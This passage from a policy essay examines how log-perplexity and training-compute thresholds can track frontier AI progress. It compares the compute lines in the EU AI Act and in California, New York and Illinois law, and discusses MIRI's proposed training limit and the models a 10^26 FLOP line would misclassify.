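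Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If it does not, and the newer tokenizer produces fewer tokens, GPT-5.2's base model was better than its similar score suggests. Suleyman suggests a solution, which is to divide by the length of the original text:

bits per byte = (log-perplexity × number of tokens) / (number of bytes × 0.693)

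This removes most of the problem with tokenizers, but companies would still have to agree on which text to use. Mowshowitz argues that companies' figures need not be comparable at first, because the most useful information is the change from one model to the next within a company. Those changes are enough to track progress, but a limit shared by all companies requires comparable figures.

Toby Ord suggests that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be an artefact of the measurement. Recent models train with more emphasis on code, so they may have improved more at predicting code than at anything else. Mowshowitz doubts this explanation but accepts that it could be right, and notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. OpenAI also concedes that skill at predicting code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, because of their training data.

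Ivanov measured loss on three mixes of text (web pages, code and miscellaneous material), each made from three datasets newer than the models' training data. The models' results on the three mixes correlated strongly, and his estimate of 52 per cent was nearly the same for each mix. Results on individual datasets agreed less consistently, which is a reason for caution about a test that uses one company's code. His sample also begins in 2025, so it cannot show whether OpenAI's curve since GPT-3.5 has the right shape.

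Developers might also try to stay within a limit by making a model's measured loss worse without making the model much less capable. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every token containing that letter, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one.

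### The unknown floor

OpenAI does not know the lowest possible loss on its test, which makes it hard to convert a gap in log-perplexity into time. The next table converts the gap between 0.76 and 0.69, the middle of Pachocki's next window. It assumes that the removable part of the loss falls by 29 per cent with each tenfold increase in effective compute, as in the Chinchilla scaling law, and that effective compute grows by 1.2 to 1.5 orders of magnitude a year.

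| Assumed floor | Removable loss at 0.76 | Removable loss at 0.69 | Increase in effective compute needed | Months needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 3-fold | 4 to 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 8-fold | 7 to 9 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 48-fold | 13 to 17 |

The floors are illustrative, and the 29 per cent rate comes from web text, so the real times could be outside this range. A developer can estimate the floor by fitting a curve to its own training runs, but such estimates can be far off. The correction to the Chinchilla formula raised its floor by 0.13, more than the 0.08 gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on OpenAI's test.

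Pachocki expects progress in log-perplexity to look slower as models approach the floor, and each small gain to bring a larger leap in ability. People tracking log-perplexity could then mistake a dangerous period for a quiet one. Small errors in log-perplexity also matter more near the floor. An error of 0.01 near 0.70 corresponds to an error of about 1.4-fold in effective compute if the floor is 0.5, and almost 2-fold if it is 0.6.

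### How much notice each measure gives

Suppose a company plans a three-month pre-training run that starts in January. In December, before it commits the chips, it knows the planned FLOP and can forecast the final loss by training several small models with the same methods and extending the curve. This forecast combines the planned compute with information about the methods, so for the developer it should be at least as informative as compute alone. But the extrapolation can be wrong, because some methods help much more in large runs than in small ones, as Gundlach and colleagues found.

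Measurements of the loss become useful well before the run ends. For the 10²⁵ FLOP model in the Chinchilla example, the formula gives a loss of 1.88 after half of the training tokens and 1.85 after all of them. By mid-February, halfway through the run, the company would therefore have a good idea of how the base model will turn out. It would have to allow for the learning-rate schedule, which usually keeps the loss higher in the middle of a run than at the end of a shorter run on the same number of tokens. The company could prepare tests and security during the remaining six weeks, but it would already have used half of the compute.

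Outsiders have more difficulty measuring loss. A cloud company can estimate a customer's compute by counting chips, but to measure loss someone has to run the model on the test text and record the probabilities it gives. A regulator would need access to the unfinished model or would have to trust the developer's figure. The test also has to stay secret, because a developer could otherwise train on it. Microsoft could use OpenAI's data only because of what Suleyman calls a special case. Newly written text, which Ivanov used, doesn't need to be secret, but it must be replaced as new models come out, which makes results from different years harder to compare.

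How much warning the public gets also depends on what companies publish. Anthropic had not released comparable figures when Mowshowitz wrote on 30 November. He suggests US securities law may be one reason, since the company had recently listed its shares and was in a quiet period until 14 December. OpenAI's chart includes an internal model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra, so the public learned that a better base model existed before its release.

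## What can a compute threshold be used for?

A compute threshold is most useful for choosing which AI models to examine closely. It can also tell a developer when to repeat its safety tests, as long as the developer also tests at regular intervals. A limit on training compute protects people only if governments set it far below the level that might be dangerous, and a limit that low also blocks many harmless models. Compute alone can't justify announcing that danger is near.

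The uses of a compute threshold require different degrees of accuracy. A regulator choosing which models to examine needs compute to rank today's models roughly by ability. A developer scheduling tests needs to know how far its new model is beyond the last one it tested. Setting a limit on compute requires confidence that every model below the limit is safe, and announcing when a dangerous capability arrives requires knowing how much compute produces it.

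### The lines in the law

Four laws use training compute to determine which general-purpose models are subject to extra duties, though two of them do not take effect until 1 January 2027. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP. California's *SB 53* (2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) and Illinois's *SB0315* each set one at 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Law | Line (FLOP) | Applies from | Main duties above the line |
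|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | August 2025 | Notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | January 2026 | Publish a report with each new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | January 2027 | Much the same as in California, but report incidents within 72 hours |
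| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | January 2027 | Transparency duties, and yearly independent audits of large developers |

In Europe, a model that exceeds the compute threshold is only presumed to be among the most capable. Heim and Koessler point out that its developer can present evidence that it poses no systemic risk. The European Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, and it can adjust the threshold as technology changes.

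The three American laws count compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. They place heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In California, these companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, defined as risks that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois definition as virtually identical. Only Illinois requires the audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

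New York changed its definition before the law took effect. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the original version covered only models that had also cost more than $100 million in compute. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) dropped the cost test and adopted California's wording. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that OpenAI has said the three states are beginning to create a de facto national framework.

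The European law gives a regulator earlier notice than California's. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the compute threshold, which can be before training starts. California treats a company as a frontier developer once it begins a run intended to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, but does not require the company to report the run. The company may not report on the model until it releases the model to others. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

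### Choosing which models to examine

Heim and Koessler argue that a first filter should be inexpensive and usable early, even if it is crude, and that a cruder measure should impose a lighter burden. A developer that crosses a compute threshold should have to notify the regulator and test the model, and the test results should then determine which safeguards the model needs. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their risks, even if no one has shown that they cause harm.

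Because more compute costs more money, a threshold can also exempt developers with small budgets. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10²⁶ operations cost about $70 million, on an optimistic assumption about chip prices, so a threshold at that level exempts universities and most small companies. Developers can't easily evade it by training with less compute, because the same methods and data would then produce a weaker model.

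Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calls the thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She notes that no government had explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. Researchers are poor at predicting which abilities appear at which scale, so nobody can tell whether a threshold is set at the right level. Some known harms, such as leaking private information from the training data, increase with model size even in models far below either threshold. She also worries that regulators with few technical staff will neglect these harms to prepare for hypothetical ones.

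One of Hooker's objections is out of date. No released model had crossed 10²⁶ FLOP when she wrote, but xAI's Grok-3 did the next year. Her point about prediction is correct, but it is a better argument against using a threshold to declare models dangerous than against using one to choose which models to test. A threshold can be useful for choosing models to test if most dangerous models are above it, even if it doesn't mark the exact point at which models become dangerous. Heim and Koessler largely agree with her about harms such as privacy violations, and they want the rules on those harms to apply regardless of a model's compute.

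If regulators gave up compute thresholds, they would also need another rule for choosing which models to test. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written in 2024, argues that testing every new model would mean thousands of evaluations of models that are very unlikely to be dangerous, which many start-ups could not afford. It suggests a threshold above GPT-4's compute and below what people then expected for GPT-5. GPT-5 probably took only about three times as much compute as GPT-4, so a threshold higher than that would not have covered it.

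Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* objects that a threshold gives developers one more reason to find ways to use less compute. That is true, but the effect is probably small, because saving tens of millions of dollars on a training run is already a strong reason.

A compute threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run works reasonably well for identifying models with high general ability, but it misses more of the models that have a particular dangerous skill, because single skills vary more among models trained with similar compute.

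### Following the leaders or following a capability

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it twice a year, to keep the EU's attention on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They argue that a 10²⁵ threshold would capture older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They also suggest tying the threshold to the largest known training run, for example by keeping it one order of magnitude lower. Hooker, too, wants a threshold that moves automatically, set at a percentile of each year's models and combined with other measures of risk.

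Any fixed threshold will soon capture more than 20 models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will have passed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 81 will have passed 10²⁶. Outsiders guess that the largest run in April 2026 took about 10²⁷ FLOP. If that is right and compute grows fivefold a year, the largest run at the end of 2028 will take about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A threshold set at a tenth of that would be about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 70 times the present American threshold.

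The disadvantage of a moving threshold is that it soon rises far above the compute needed for any given capability. Suppose a capability needs exactly as much compute as today's threshold. If the threshold rises fivefold in a year while better methods cut the compute needed three- to sixfold, a developer could then produce the same capability with one-fifteenth to one-thirtieth of the new threshold.

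A regulator who wants to examine the first model with a new capability can leave the threshold fixed. One who wants to control every model with that capability would have to lower it each year, bringing in more and more developers. Erben and colleagues treat the choice between these goals as an open question for the EU. The goal has to be chosen before anyone can judge whether a particular threshold is right.

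### Deciding when to test again

A developer can use compute to schedule tests without knowing how much compute is dangerous. The 2023 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. Anthropic aimed to design the tests so that a model would trigger an alarm at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. A model just below the alarm level would be tested again after a fourfold increase, when it would still need about 1.5 times as much effective compute to become dangerous.

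Developers can use a compute threshold to argue that a new model is safe because it is only slightly more capable than one that passed its safety tests. If the old model needed at least six times its effective compute to become dangerous, and the new model has twice the old one's effective compute, then the new model is still at least a factor of three below the threshold. This argument depends on testing the old model well and correctly estimating the increase in effective compute. That increase is hard to estimate before the new model exists.

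Raw FLOP can't replace effective compute for deciding when a model needs new tests. A rule based on raw FLOP would have treated OpenAI's o1 as almost the same model as GPT-4o and required no new tests, even though reasoning training had made o1 far more capable.

Anthropic's 2023 policy partly allowed for this by also requiring tests every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. The 2024 version kept the fourfold step, judged by automated tests in risky subjects, and added a requirement for a new assessment after six months of accumulated post-training improvements. A rewrite that took effect in February 2026 is built around Risk Reports, which assess the danger from the company's models.

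Testing at fixed dates catches improvements that add no compute, but it allows larger jumps between tests when progress accelerates. At the earlier pace, six months of progress was equivalent to a four- to sixfold increase in effective compute. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, as METR found at Anthropic, the increase is 14- to 27-fold. A developer would be safer testing after a set time or a set increase in effective compute, whichever came first.

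### Limiting training

A limit on training has to work without testing the model, because it is meant to stop a dangerous model from being built. MIRI proposes such a limit in an illustrative international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until developers can build it safely. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would have to declare runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP and get them approved, and monitors could pause them. People could keep using existing models, including those trained above this limit, but could not post-train them with more than 10²³ FLOP.

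MIRI judges that even the leading models of the time, trained with hundreds of times more than 10²⁴ FLOP, were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. It still wants a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP to leave a wide margin, because nobody knows how much compute superintelligence needs, current tests may miss abilities, and methods will improve in the one or two years before an agreement takes effect.

A rough calculation shows how these reasons lead to such a low number. Suppose that Grok-3's 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP is safe with the methods of 2025. If the compute needed for a capability falls three- to sixfold a year, two years of progress will reduce it by a factor of 9 to 36. Allowing another 5- to 20-fold for improvements after pre-training puts the safe limit between 6 × 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP. The two allowances overlap, so this range is probably too strict. But with MIRI's own estimate of catch-up progress,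 16- to 60-fold a year, the range is about 10²³ to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP even without the second allowance.

The limit would also have to keep falling if methods continued to improve. MIRI's agreement would therefore restrict research on algorithms, and monitors would check that approved runs used only methods that existed before the agreement.

According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a training limit works only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters of chips and every model below the limit is harmless. MIRI proposes monitoring clusters larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, and it estimates that a cluster of 16 would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers could get around this by spreading a training run over many small clusters. Governments might respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or by asking internet providers to look for suspicious data traffic, but closer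 monitoring would also intrude on a larger number of legitimate users.

The limit would block useful work even if everyone obeyed it. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs only around $1 million, so the limit would apply far beyond the leading companies. It would even cover a DNA model like Evo 2 unless negotiators made an exception. MIRI suggests exceptions for medical technology and self-driving vehicles, and accepts that setting the limit too low would give up a huge amount of value.

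*Small models, big threats* (2026) compared the compute needed for harmful uses of small models with the compute needed for ordinary business and academic work. It found that compute limits low enough to block the harmful uses would also significantly disrupt the ordinary work.

Some gains would still be possible under the ban. The reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, for example, took only about 2 × 10²² FLOP, well below the post-training limit. MIRI's proposal is easiest to defend for someone who thinks a single mistake could be irreversible. Such a low limit would be hard to justify for hazards that society could contain or recover from, when better tests could allow a higher one.

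### The errors of a line at 10²⁶ FLOP

The table lists kinds of model that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would misclassify. The examples illustrate each kind, and nobody has shown that Evo 2 or Composer 2.5 is dangerous.

| Kind of model | Example | Training compute (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller base model with strong post-training | GPT-5, which OpenAI treated as High in biology | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Misses a dangerous model |
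| Small student of a powerful teacher | A student with 8 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10²² | Misses a dangerous model |
| Specialised biological model | Evo 2 | 2 × 10²⁴ | Misses a dangerous model |
| Another company's model with new post-training | Cursor's Composer 2.5 | Not published | May miss a dangerous model |
| Model made dangerous by tools or longer computation | Any model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP | Unchanged | Misses a dangerous model |
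| Large model with less efficient methods | Grok-3, which has less general ability than GPT-5 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | May catch a harmless model |
| Large model without hazardous knowledge | A general model trained on filtered data | Over 10²⁶ | May catch a harmless model |
| Ordinary model of a later year | Many of the 81 models projected by 2028 | Over 10²⁶ | Catches harmless models |

Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP would catch GPT-5, but it would also roughly double the number of models caught by 2028 and still miss Evo 2 and the small student model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that people differ in which kind of error they will tolerate. An unnecessary audit wastes money and staff time, while an unexamined dangerous model could cause a catastrophe. It is therefore reasonable to audit some models that turn out to be harmless, as long as regulators have enough staff to examine all the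 models the threshold catches.

California's law misses some models because of how it defines the models and developers it covers, rather than because its compute threshold is too high. It covers only models trained on broad data and designed for general use, which excludes a specialised biological model however much compute was used to train it. The law also seems to count a company as a frontier developer only if the company itself uses more than 10²⁶ FLOP. A company that adapted someone else's large model with a modest amount of post-training would then not have a frontier developer's duties, even if its version was the first to cross a capability threshold.

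Developers might also stay below a compute threshold on purpose. Ansari cites four ways to do so while still producing a frontier capability: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using more computation when the model runs.

Others might underreport their compute. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. This would produce some false accusations. With a spread of half an order of magnitude, about 2 per cent of honestly reported models, or about four in 165, would perform as well as typical models with ten times their compute.

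In the EU, the Commission can correct errors in individual cases by including a model below the compute threshold or exempting one above it. California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions to the legislature each year, starting by January 2027. In the law's opening findings, the legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

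### What a warning needs besides compute

A forecaster can be confident that the next model will cross a threshold only if tests of earlier models have located that threshold within a narrow range. The most useful test results are scores for the separate steps of a dangerous task. Testers should give the model the tools and computation that a determined attacker could afford, or they will underestimate how close the model is to the threshold.

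The forecaster also needs to know what will change between the tested model and the next one. Besides the planned FLOP, the developer would have to disclose the new base model's predicted loss, the plans for reinforcement learning, the names of any teacher models, and whether the training data covers hazardous subjects. Two runs of 10²⁷ FLOP could differ in all of these.

Erben and colleagues propose a timetable of notices that could include this information. A developer would send a first notice three to four weeks before training, a fuller one when training ended and another when the model was final. The first would give the number and type of chips, their expected utilisation, the length of the run and the basic design of the model. A regulator can use these figures to check the FLOP total but not to judge the danger. Adding the previous model's step-by-step scores would take the developer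 little extra work if it had already run those tests.

The first notice could also include the developer's forecast of the new model's scores. After a few models, the regulator could compare the forecasts with the results to judge how far to trust the next forecast. The regulator would also need updates after the final notice, since a finished model can still improve.
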